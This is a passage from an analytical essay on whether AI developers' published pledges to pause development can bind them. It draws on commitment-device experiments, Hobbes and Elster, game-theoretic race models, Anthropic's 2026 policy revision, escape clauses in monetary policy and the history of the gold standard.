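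John thinks many clients defaulted because they underestimated how strong their own temptation would be. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because random misfortunes would have stopped people at various points, and most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the plan. The clients who seemed most aware of their temptation were less likely to sign up, but chose higher penalties when they did and defaulted less often. Like the hypothetical developer with a penalty of 11, the defaulters were worse off than if they had promised nothing.

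### How much carries over to companies

None of these experiments tested a firm. The savers were trying to control themselves, whereas a developer that promises to pause is mostly trying to influence others. The results that depend least on psychology should therefore carry over best. A penalty smaller than the temptation did not stop John's clients and will not stop a developer, and a company has at least as much reason as a saver to use an exception that nobody checks.

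Companies might be even harder to bind with a penalty than individuals. Rachel would pay the $1,000 herself, but if a developer breaks a promise, its shareholders pay the fine, and the executive who made the decision may have left by the time it is due. A penalty that is large for the company can therefore matter little to the person deciding. Companies do have lawyers and strategists who can estimate future temptations, so they should be less prone to the mistake John's clients made. But this also means that a company that chooses a weak device is more likely to have done so knowingly.

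The success of soft devices is less likely to carry over. Dupas and Robinson attribute the effect of the unlocked box in Kenya largely to mental accounting, the habit of treating money as reserved once one has put it aside for a purpose. A board of directors is unlikely to feel the same way about a policy commitment.

The best-known soft device is Save More Tomorrow, an American pension plan in which workers agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Ashraf and colleagues report that participants' savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of income in 40 months. Workers could leave at any time by filling in a single form, as Giné and colleagues point out. The plan succeeded without binding anyone, partly because saving more was the default once workers had joined. At an AI developer, training runs and product launches usually go ahead unless somebody stops them, so a pause needs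 a decision, probably an unpopular one. A policy could reverse this default by requiring fresh approval before each stage of work and halting the work if no approval came.

The experiments also don't show whether binding is a good idea in a particular case. Bryan and colleagues note that for Rachel, the answer depends on whether her judgment about the run is better beforehand or in the middle of it. She may be too optimistic about the pain when she signs the contract, and by the sixth mile she knows exactly how much her knees hurt. Similarly, a developer knows more when its model reaches a trigger than it did when it wrote the policy, so a strict device may hold the developer to a mistake.

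### The promiser who can release itself

Ulysses, the savers and Rachel relied on a crew, a bank and a friend, respectively, to hold them to their commitments. An AI developer that publishes a safety policy, and can rewrite it at will, may have nobody in this role. Thomas Hobbes thought that such a promise was no promise at all. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". He argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.

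The argument also applies to a company's power to amend its safety policy. A policy could have a precise trigger, a mandatory pause, no exceptions, and an outside evaluator whose findings are final. If the evaluator were due to report on Monday that a model had reached the trigger, the company could publish a new version without the pause on Sunday. It would have complied with its policy at every moment, and the careful drafting would have achieved nothing. All twelve developers with published policies provide for updates, so each could in principle do this unless something restricts how it amends the text.

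Promises to other people escape Hobbes's objection because only the recipient can release the person who made the promise, which is why contracts can bind. Bryan and colleagues explain that the law will enforce a commitment contract only if the other party receives something in return, though it can be as small as a peppercorn. Employees, customers and the public may rely on a company's published policy, but normally none of them can refuse to release the company from it. A developer could change this by writing the same promise into a contract with a large customer or an investor, whose consent it would then need to drop the promise.

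Hobbes also assumed that a sovereign who can release himself from a promise can do so without penalty. A company that publicly deletes its promise to pause may lose employees who joined because of it, along with the trust of customers and lawmakers. On this view, a policy that the company can amend at will is still a commitment device, of the kind that works by penalizing a broken promise. It holds if the damage to the company's reputation would be at least as large as the gain from dropping the promise.

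This reply is correct but incomplete, because the consequences of a release depend on people noticing it. Meta edited its framework without changing the version number, which shows how easily a change can escape attention. Even when a revision is announced, the change that matters can be hard to find among the others. Zhu counted 306 material changes across twelve revisions, or about 25 per revision.

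A company also does less damage to its reputation if it drops a pledge to pause before the pledge takes effect. A company that keeps working after its model has reached the trigger has plainly broken its word, whereas one that removed the pause six months earlier, citing new research, has not. The second company's reasons might be good, and because outsiders can't easily tell, many will give it the benefit of the doubt. The first developer to drop a pledge also stands out more than later ones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that four leading developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, so a fifth would have attracted less notice by then.

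Hobbes was right that a company with an unrestricted power to amend its policy can remove any duty the policy imposes. But the company still faces a penalty, so he was wrong to conclude that nothing binds it. Nobody has set the size of that penalty, and it tends to be smallest for the companies that revise their policies most often.

### Who binds whom inside a company

Hobbes's objection and the reply both treat the promiser as a single person, and Elster came to doubt that this makes sense for groups. He had once been willing to see a constitution as a society binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the idea. Constitution-makers, he observed, often want to bind other people, such as the majority that may defeat them at the next election. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip as saying that in politics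 people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also doubted that a constitution can bind a society as the rope bound Ulysses, because nothing outside the society holds it to the constitution.

The same doubt applies to a company's safety policy. The company's founders may want to restrain whoever runs it after them. Its safety researchers may want to restrain the people who sell its products, and its chief executive may want protection from investors impatient for a release. The chief executive's position resembles that of Schelling's negotiator. If she can truthfully say that the policy forbids the release, she is in a strong position because investors gain nothing by pressing her. If the policy leaves the final decision to her, she loses this excuse and investors can press her to approve the release. Discretionary wording can therefore weaken even an executive who sincerely wants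 to pause.

Elster's point is partly encouraging for a company, because binding somebody else is much easier than binding oneself. Hobbes's objection applies fully only when the people who are tempted to break the policy can also rewrite it. If a chief executive wants to continue and only the board can amend the policy, she is bound to somebody other than herself. This helps little if the board answers to the same investors and wants the same release. Giving the decision to a safety committee also helps little if management can override it, which was the Future of Life Institute's complaint about OpenAI.

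Ulysses solved this problem by plugging his crew's ears with wax. He told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and he could rely on them because they could not hear the song. A company would similarly need to give the power to amend its commitment to people who gain little from continuing, for instance because they own no shares in it. But the wax had a drawback of the kind Rogoff described, since the crew also could not have heard Ulysses shout a warning about rocks ahead.

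## Competitive pressure: when precommitment is needed most and costs most

One premise of the argument against discretionary wording is that competition widens the gap between a developer's incentives when it makes a promise and its incentives when a model reaches the trigger. People often conclude that precommitment matters most in a race. They may mean that a developer is most tempted to continue when a rival is close, so its promise then needs the largest penalty behind it. They may also mean that a developer visibly bound to pause can change what its rivals do, which it cannot do by deciding privately at the last moment. The first claim holds up well, but the second depends on what the rivals are like.

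### A closer rival makes pausing more expensive

The hypothetical developer of the earlier sections lost 20 by pausing at the trigger and 8 by continuing. Suppose the loss of 20 applies when a rival is close behind. With a long lead, the developer loses only 10 by pausing, because it will probably still be ahead when it resumes. It loses 35 if a rival is level with it, because customers and engineers leave during the pause and may not return. The other figures, which are also illustrative, stay the same, including the gain of 30 from being believed and the even chance of reaching the trigger.

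| Position of the nearest rival | Cost of pausing | Smallest penalty that works | Worth of a believed promise | Commitment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 10 | 2 | 25 | 29 |
| Close | 20 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Level | 35 | 27 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

As the rival catches up, the penalty needed rises from 2 to 27, while the developer's gain from being bound falls from 29 to 16.5. Competition therefore weakens the developer's incentive to adopt a commitment device even as the need for one grows.

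Suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is 20. The developer then loses 28 by continuing, so it keeps its promise as long as it would lose no more than that by pausing. It keeps the promise in the first two cases and breaks it in the third. Outsiders can foresee this, so with a level rival the developer never receives the 30 and has an even chance of losing 28. Its expected result is −14, which is worse than if it had promised nothing.

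Even so, the developer would like to be bound when its rival is level, since a believed promise is worth 30 − ½ × 35 = 12.5, against −4 without one. If the pause costs c, the promise is worth making when 30 − ½c is at least −4, so for any cost up to 68. When the cost is between 28 and 68, the developer would gain from a binding promise, but the penalty of 20 is too small to make its promise binding. The developer may also have to set the penalty years before it knows how close its rivals will be, and a company that wrote its policy while far ahead might think a penalty of 2 was enough.

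By late 2026 none of the leading developers had an obviously long lead. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranked a Google model first in late October and an Anthropic model first by mid-November, with OpenAI second. Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Vonk (2026) stressed in a blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, how far the public models lag behind those running inside the laboratories, so the true gaps between developers could be larger or smaller than the rankings show.

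### Whether a rival slows down or speeds up

So far, the rival's behavior has been held fixed. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, 1985) named the two ways a rival can respond. Actions are strategic complements if one firm doing more makes the other want to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. When the developer slows down, the rival also slows if speed is a strategic complement, but speeds up if it is a strategic substitute.

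The table gives payoffs for two invented rivals, on a scale of its own.

| Rival | Developer's choice | Rival's payoff if it slows | Rival's payoff if it presses on | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Slows | 6 | 5 | Slows |
| Matching | Presses on | 1 | 3 | Presses on |
| Opportunistic | Slows | 3 | 7 | Presses on |
| Opportunistic | Presses on | 2 | 1 | Slows |

The matching rival hurries mainly because it is afraid of losing. Committing to slow down is valuable against this rival because it will slow down too. The opportunistic rival holds back while the developer presses on, perhaps because it sees little chance of winning, but speeds up once the developer commits to slowing down. The commitment is then harmful, particularly if the rival has weaker safeguards. Some companies will press on whatever anyone else does, so the commitment has no effect on them.

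The matching rival responds to a commitment only if it believes the commitment before making its own choice. If a policy leaves the final decision to the developer's management, a rival that expects management to continue will continue too. Discretionary wording therefore loses the benefit of committing when the rival is a matching one, but it also avoids the harm of committing when the rival is opportunistic.

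A rival's response also changes the cost of the pause. If an evenly matched rival slows down when the hypothetical developer pauses, the cost might drop from 35 to 20, and the penalty of 20 would again be large enough. If the rival speeds up, the cost could rise well above 35.

Whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company slows depends partly on what they are competing for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which every surviving company keeps a business worth B and the winner also receives a prize Π. When one of N evenly matched companies slows a little, the others slow too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. One company's restraint improves the others' odds of winning. If the prize makes up most of what they stand to gain, better odds give them more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become more careful.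 They already had a lot to lose if the prize is small beside B, and the main effect is then that a month's head start improves their odds by more than before, so they speed up.

With two companies, the condition always holds. With three, it holds only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times B. A crowded race is therefore more likely to include companies that speed up when a rival slows down.

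Experiments give some evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two players act as companies and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe always gives a higher payoff that round, but each Unsafe choice raises the player's chance of losing everything at the end. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the players don't know which will be the last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found, in a similar race, that people took account of their opponent's previous choice and that those who lagged were more likely to choose Unsafe.

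The reciprocity suggests that one developer's restraint could spread to others. But a developer that pauses alone may fall behind, and the effect of lagging suggests that it may then take more risks itself. The volunteers in the game had no shareholders or safety staff, so the experiment is better evidence that both reactions exist than of how strong either would be in a company.

### What models of the race find

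The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Teams skimp on safety to finish first, and they skimp more if they strongly dislike the idea of a rival winning. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

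Gan's model puts figures on the effect of competition. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all. A company that speeds up gets its reward sooner and improves its odds of winning the prize, but bears only its own share of the extra danger. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

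Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Cumulative hazard, H, is a running total of risk, and the corresponding probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the expression comes to about 8.3 percent. A rule that bound all three companies equally would require only 0.25 percent, because no company would gain better odds and the calculation would include all the danger. A racing company therefore rejects many delays that all three would welcome if they had to delay together.

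In Gan's main scenario, the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario, and the model compares them with the results of a common rule for all three companies. Under that rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A company acting alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

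Most of that improvement comes from the restrained company's own conduct. Gan's formula for total hazard implies that the risk would have been about 61 percent if its rivals had not reacted, so their response accounts for only four percentage points of the improvement.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on a single measure of the danger of racing, λ:

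- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to the pace of safety research.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety can each sustain itself.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed whatever happens no longer makes sense for both firms, but keeping pace still does.

The middle range is the most interesting for a developer considering a promise. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, its boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. If the firms start level, each earns 0.4 when both keep pace with safety and about 0.34 when both race. Yet a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns slightly less than by racing from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448). Both firms would prefer the slower outcome, but neither can reach it by slowing down alone, because each has to expect the other to respond.

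This also explains why information is dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first model, each team chooses only once, so the only way it can use what it learns about a close rival is to cut its own precautions. In the second, firms keep choosing, so they can see when a rival speeds up and respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up.

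All these results depend on strong simplifications. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and never changes it. Fudenberg and Koh's model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* include only two firms, and in both, safety improves at a rate the firms cannot influence. In these models, a pause never drives away a company's safety researchers or puts a more reckless rival in the lead, which are the outcomes that worry Anthropic.

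### The argument against pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did. An executive's explanation, as Semafor reported, was that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a fuller argument, which comes to this:

1. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, not on what one does.
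2. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place, others may carry on without strong ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
5. So a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, and no developer should commit itself to one unconditionally.

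Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The total danger depends on every developer, so a developer that pauses removes its own share. The pause makes the world less safe only if the harm described in steps 3 and 4 is larger than that reduction. In Gan's main scenario, each of the three companies contributes a third of the hazard, so the danger from the other two would have to grow by nearly half before a lone pause increased the total. That could happen if they were much more careless than the company that paused, or if the pause let them relax their precautions. In Gan's model, all the companies put the same share of their computing power into safety, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

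The second step seemed reasonable in early 2026, when no leading developer had offered to pause. The third doesn't follow from it. If the leader pauses, the runner-up sets the pace, and it may be nearly as careful as the leader or much less so. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on evidence about the particular companies that would take the lead.

How much a pause sets back safety research depends on how long it lasts and what it stops. A developer that delays a new model for three months can keep selling the old one and keep its safety researchers at work on it. A developer that paused for several years would probably lose its revenue, its best people and its access to the most capable models. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on its new policy, had a long pause in mind in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought that meeting the highest security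 standards in the old policy could require pausing for years. He also noted that some risks may not appear until models are very advanced, which would make them hard to study for a developer that had fallen behind.

The argument also relies on dividing developers into responsible ones and the rest. METR drew a similar line in 2023 between "cautious" and "incautious" developers when it proposed an escape clause. But whether a company is cautious depends on how it acts. A developer that continues without the required safeguards after its model has reached the trigger is doing what it fears its rivals will do, and its good record does not make that model any safer. If each leading developer considers itself the careful one, each can use the same argument, and none will pause.

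Still, a company that continues development with most of the safeguards in place and publishes an honest account of the remaining danger is behaving better than one that does neither. If only those two companies could lead the field, the world would lose something if the better one dropped out. Outsiders can give this argument weight only to the extent that they can verify the difference between the companies.

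Even if every step of the argument is right, the conclusion is only that pausing alone could do harm in some circumstances. That justifies an exception for those circumstances, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to a developer's discretion when it is well ahead. Anthropic accepts this, since it promises in the same policy to delay if it has a significant lead.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

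In a prisoner's dilemma over pausing AI development, each developer does better by continuing, whether or not the others pause, but they would all rather everyone paused than everyone continued. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the leading developers in July, on the grounds that none of them could risk slowing down alone. If the label fits, all of them would gain from a binding agreement to pause, and a company that drops its own pledge to pause may look like the first that would break the agreement.

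Karnofsky answered this objection by denying that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he did not name, would treat a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He also doubted that any leading company would pause for long because of a policy like Anthropic's, so he saw little loss in admitting this.

His reason does not settle whether the label fits, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side also treats the other's pause as an opportunity. The label would be wrong if some rival preferred a race to a joint pause, perhaps because it thought the danger was small or expected a pause to keep it in third place. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, for example, both firms earn more when both race than when both pause, so they have no reason to agree to pause, even if everyone else would benefit if they did.

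Since February, several industry leaders have said they would welcome a joint slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported Amodei's call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

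If these people meant what they said, the race among their companies looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky allowed. But anyone can support a slowdown that depends on everyone else without giving anything up. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow down and was certain that Musk never would.

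A lone pause might also persuade others that the danger is real. Giving up 35 to pause is better evidence of a company's alarm than an essay, because a company that saw little danger would not give up so much. The evidence is strongest when rivals are level and a company gives up the most by pausing. The policy's wording affects what outsiders learn from the pause. If the policy requires a pause at a particular test result, they learn that a model has produced that result, whereas if management was free to choose, they learn what management believes and may wonder about its other motives.

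Karnofsky considered this possibility and was mostly unconvinced. He described a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to makers of biological weapons. Nine months later, after much more research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded and would encourage its rivals, who might find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also compared the race to a game in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw, so a company that falls behind by pausing may lose influence over any later agreement.

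He allowed that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he had very little confidence that anyone could describe that situation precisely enough in advance to commit to it. This objection is strongest against triggers that operate at the first suspicion of danger. A developer could set the trigger later, at a result that sceptics would also find alarming, but it would then have to accept more risk before pausing.

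### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can avoid much of the disadvantage of pausing alone by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. Suppose the developer in the payoff table can observe the rival and promises to copy it. The matching rival then gets 6 if both slow and 3 if both press on, so it slows. The opportunistic rival can no longer get 7 by pressing on while the developer waits. It gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both press on, so it slows as well. A conditional promise would still fail with a rival that would rather race than slow down together.

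Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms that choose repeatedly. Each firm keeps pace with safety as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops. This arrangement can last if the danger is low enough for the threat to race to remain credible and each firm earns at least as much when both keep pace as when both race.

The promise to pause still needs a penalty. If the rival's restraint reduces the hypothetical developer's loss from pausing to 20, the developer would still gain 12 by continuing while the rival waits. The threat to continue needs no penalty, because the developer will want to carry it out.

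In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic makes three conditional promises. First, if it has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. Third, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

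Anthropic's duty to delay when ahead applies when a pause sacrifices the least, and the hypothetical developer needs a penalty of only 2. When rivals are close or level, Anthropic must delay only if every relevant competitor has strong protections, so one competitor without them frees Anthropic from the duty. This follows from the argument against pausing while others continue, but it leaves no promise to delay in the situation that Anthropic considered likely. OpenAI's policy also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

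Anthropic's conditional promise also leaves it free to continue when evidence about its rivals is poor, because its duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence. A stricter policy could require it to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was about to overtake it. Karnofsky opposed commitments that would require a pause when evidence about competitors was lacking, because they could force the company into an expensive pause that nobody thought wise. He conceded that it is very hard to learn about competitors' safeguards, or even about the capabilities of models they are still training or using only internally. Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applied and would have to use its best judgment.

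Secrecy can also destroy an agreement that both sides want. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens if a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. When racing is only moderately dangerous, the firms can sustain a pace that matches safety only if L is below a certain limit. Above that limit, a firm does better by racing secretly. When racing is dangerous enough, the firms can sustain the slower pace whatever the delay, because racing is too risky to be worthwhile even if undetected.

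Outside inspectors could shorten the delay. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was permanently opening its safety practices to such inspectors. Inspectors at one company cannot show it what its rivals are doing, so a promise that depends on rivals requires similar access to all of them. Vonk noted that only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan was a commitment, and that the other two were requests to everyone else. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, which could apply to companies that decline such requests.

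Later in September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan analyses. Each agreed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord has no penalties, does not limit how fast they develop AI, and does not require them to publish the findings. An auditor could therefore approve a company's safety controls without its rivals learning how quickly it was training its next model.

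## Escape clauses: exceptions that preserve a rule and exceptions that undo it

A developer has good reason to write an exception into its promise for cases where pausing alone could do harm while rivals continue. But it will be tempted to use this escape clause whenever a pause is expensive, even if pausing would do no harm.

An exception for court orders preserves a commitment, because anyone can read the order and check whether the exception applies. Economists call a promise with this kind of planned, checkable exception a contingent rule. An exception for cases where "rivals are acting irresponsibly" is harder to check, because the developer would be the judge of its rivals.

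Obstfeld (1991) makes a similar distinction in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. A binding rule determines when a nondiscretionary escape clause applies, while a policymaker can invoke a discretionary one whenever she chooses, but at a personal cost. This exit cost can be financial, reputational or procedural. If no outsider can rule on whether the exception applies, the exit cost is the main thing that stops the promiser from using it all the time.

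### Why a costly exit can beat a strict rule

An ideal contingent rule would specify what to do in every circumstance, but nobody can write one for events that have rarely or never happened. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered a central bank that doesn't know exactly how the economy works or how likely various shocks are, and can't wait until it has learned enough to write a formal response to a rare one. They favoured having the bank follow a simple rule that outsiders can verify and use discretion when something exceptional happens.

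The mixture works only if the bank doesn't treat every month as exceptional. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) shows how a penalty for overriding the bank can prevent this. As in Rogoff's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss her, but only by accepting a penalty. After a small shock, dismissing her isn't worth the penalty, so she can ignore the government's wishes and keep inflation low. After an extreme shock, she knows it would be, so she gives way and helps the economy. The public gets low inflation most of the time and a flexible response in a crisis.

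The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections shows the same effect. At the trigger, it loses 8 if it continues and 10, 20 or 35 if it pauses, depending on how close its nearest rival is. If using the exit carries no penalty, it continues in all three cases, because 8 is always the smaller loss. If using the exit carries a penalty of 15, the loss from continuing rises to 23, so the developer pauses when pausing would lose it 10 or 20 and continues when pausing would lose it 35. The table shows its losses at the trigger. All the figures are again invented.

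| Cost of pausing | Free exit | Exit cost of 15 | Strict promise with a large enough penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (continues) | 10 (pauses) | 10 (pauses) |
| 20 | 8 (continues) | 20 (pauses) | 20 (pauses) |
| 35 | 8 (continues) | 23 (exits) | 35 (pauses) |

In the bottom row, the developer with an exit cost of 15 exits openly and pays that cost. Outsiders who see it pay learn that a pause would have cost it more than 23, but they would learn almost nothing from a free exit.

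An escape clause can leave the developer worse off than a strict promise. Suppose the three cases are equally likely, and the developer's gain from being believed is 30 times the share of cases in which people expect it to pause. With an exit cost of 15, people expect a pause in two cases out of three, so the developer gains 20 and has a 50% chance of a loss averaging 17.7, for an expected result of about 11.2. A strict promise gives 19.2, and a free exit gives −4. The clause is much better than full discretion but worse than the strict promise, because the developer uses it too often. In advance, the developer would prefer to be bound even when pausing costs 35.

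The result changes if the exit covers only rare, extreme cases. Suppose that a pause would usually cost 20, but one time in ten it would cost 100, perhaps because it would bankrupt the company. The strict promise is then worth 30 − ½ × 28 = 16. With an exit cost of 15, the developer gains 27 from people who expect it to pause nine times in ten, and its average loss at the trigger is 20.3, so the promise with the exit is worth 16.85. The improvement is small, but the strict promise also needs a penalty of 92 to hold in the extreme case. If nobody can arrange a penalty that large, the developer will break the strict promise in that case, and outsiders will foresee this.

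These sums leave out the harm to other people, who might prefer the strict promise even when the developer doesn't.

Who bears the exit cost also matters. In Obstfeld's model, a cost that falls on society as a whole cannot make the policymaker follow the best rule. The cost has to hurt her without hurting everyone else, and his example is a salary cut that returns money to the government's budget. Companies face the same problem because shareholders bear most of the loss when an executive chooses to exit.

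### When people expect the exit

An escape clause can do harm before anyone uses it. If people expect a government to use the clause, they may act in ways that make following the rule more painful, and the government may then use the clause when it otherwise would not have.

Obstfeld works this out for a country that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue. Workers and firms agree on wages first. The government then sees how bad the economic shock is and decides whether to devalue. Its gain from devaluing is proportional to

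(φ + k + u)²

where φ is the devaluation people expected on average when they set wages, k measures how far the government's employment target lies above the normal level, and u is the shock. It devalues if this gain exceeds the exit cost. Because φ is inside the bracket, people who expect a devaluation make it more attractive. They demand higher wages to protect themselves, the higher wages cause unemployment if the currency holds its value, and the government devalues to bring unemployment down.

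The same exit cost can therefore lead to more than one outcome. Obstfeld measures how bad each outcome is by asking how much more volatile the shocks would have to be to do equal damage to a government that could commit perfectly. One of his examples gives these figures:

| Arrangement | Chance of devaluation in each period | Extra volatility that would do equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate with no exit | 0 | 216 percent |
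| Costly exit, few devaluations expected | 13.5 percent | 190 percent |
| Same exit cost, many devaluations expected | 44.6 percent | 265 percent |

The escape clause does better than the fixed rate if people expect the government to use it rarely, and worse if they expect frequent use. The government and the clause are the same in the last two rows. In another example, where the government is somewhat less willing to accommodate what people expect, two of the three possible outcomes are far worse than a fixed rate. Obstfeld concludes that the right exit cost is necessary but not sufficient. If the bad outcome is a serious risk, he suggests that an exit cost high enough to rule out devaluation might be best.

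This problem doesn't arise in his model when the government targets close to normal employment and is fairly reluctant to accommodate. The model then has a single outcome, and the escape clause does better than both the fixed rate and full discretion. The government devalues in 31 percent of periods in that example, so an exit doesn't have to be very rare to be useful.

Obstfeld had in mind the European Monetary System, whose members fixed their exchange rates but could change them. In September 1992, after heavy selling of the pound, Britain left the system's Exchange Rate Mechanism, and the following August the remaining members widened the permitted range for most currencies to 15 percent either side of the agreed rate. In a later paper on currency crises, Obstfeld argues that some happen only because traders expect them. He thought older theories, which ignored how governments respond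 to markets, explained little about the events of 1992 and 1993. But other countries had real economic weaknesses then, and it is hard to tell how many would have kept their exchange rates if traders had been calmer.

An AI developer could get caught in the same circle through its rivals. Suppose the hypothetical developer faces a matching rival, which slows down if it expects the developer to pause and speeds up otherwise. If the rival expects a pause, the developer would lose 20 by pausing and 23 by exiting, so it pauses. If the rival expects an exit, it speeds up and draws level. The developer would then lose 35 by pausing, so it exits. Either way, the rival's expectation proves correct. Any exit cost of at least 12 but less than 27 allows both outcomes. At 27 or more, the developer pauses even if its rival has sped up, so a rival that understands this has no reason to expect an exit.

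### How governments left the gold standard and came back

A government on the gold standard promised to exchange its money for gold at a fixed price. In wartime, this promise stopped it from printing money to pay its army. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries followed a contingent rule. They could suspend gold payments during a war and for an adjustment period afterward, on the understanding that they would then resume at the old price. In the simplest version, the adjustment period is the same after every war, so people who lend to the government know roughly when they can expect gold again.

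A long suspension in England severely tested this understanding. On 26 February 1797, with a French invasion threatening and a run on the country banks draining its reserves, the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war ended, because the Bank asked for more time whenever a resumption date approached. Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements after 1815 as discretion. But Parliament set a timetable in 1819 and kept to the old price, despite objections from farmers and manufacturers hurt by falling prices. England suspended convertibility again in the First World War and restored it in 1925, again at the old price, after a painful deflation.

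The United States came closer to staying off gold. The government issued paper notes called greenbacks during the Civil War, and Americans argued for more than a decade afterward about whether to make them convertible into gold. Congress passed the Resumption Act in 1875 by a majority of one, and the government resumed gold payments on 1 January 1879 at the prewar price of $20.67 an ounce. Investors seem to have trusted that gold payments would resume, since they accepted lower interest on bonds payable in greenbacks than on bonds payable in gold. They had little reason to do so unless they expected the greenback to gain value.

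Italy joined the gold standard in 1865 and left in May 1866, when it went to war with Austria. The war was over within months, but large budget deficits kept the country off gold until 1883. It left again in 1894 and did not return until 1927, at a much lower value of the lira. The interest that investors demanded on Italian government bonds, above what they accepted on French ones, gives an idea of what the broken promise cost:

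| Period | Italy's position | Average extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–1883 | Off gold | More than 2 percentage points |
| 1884–1894 | On gold | Close to zero |
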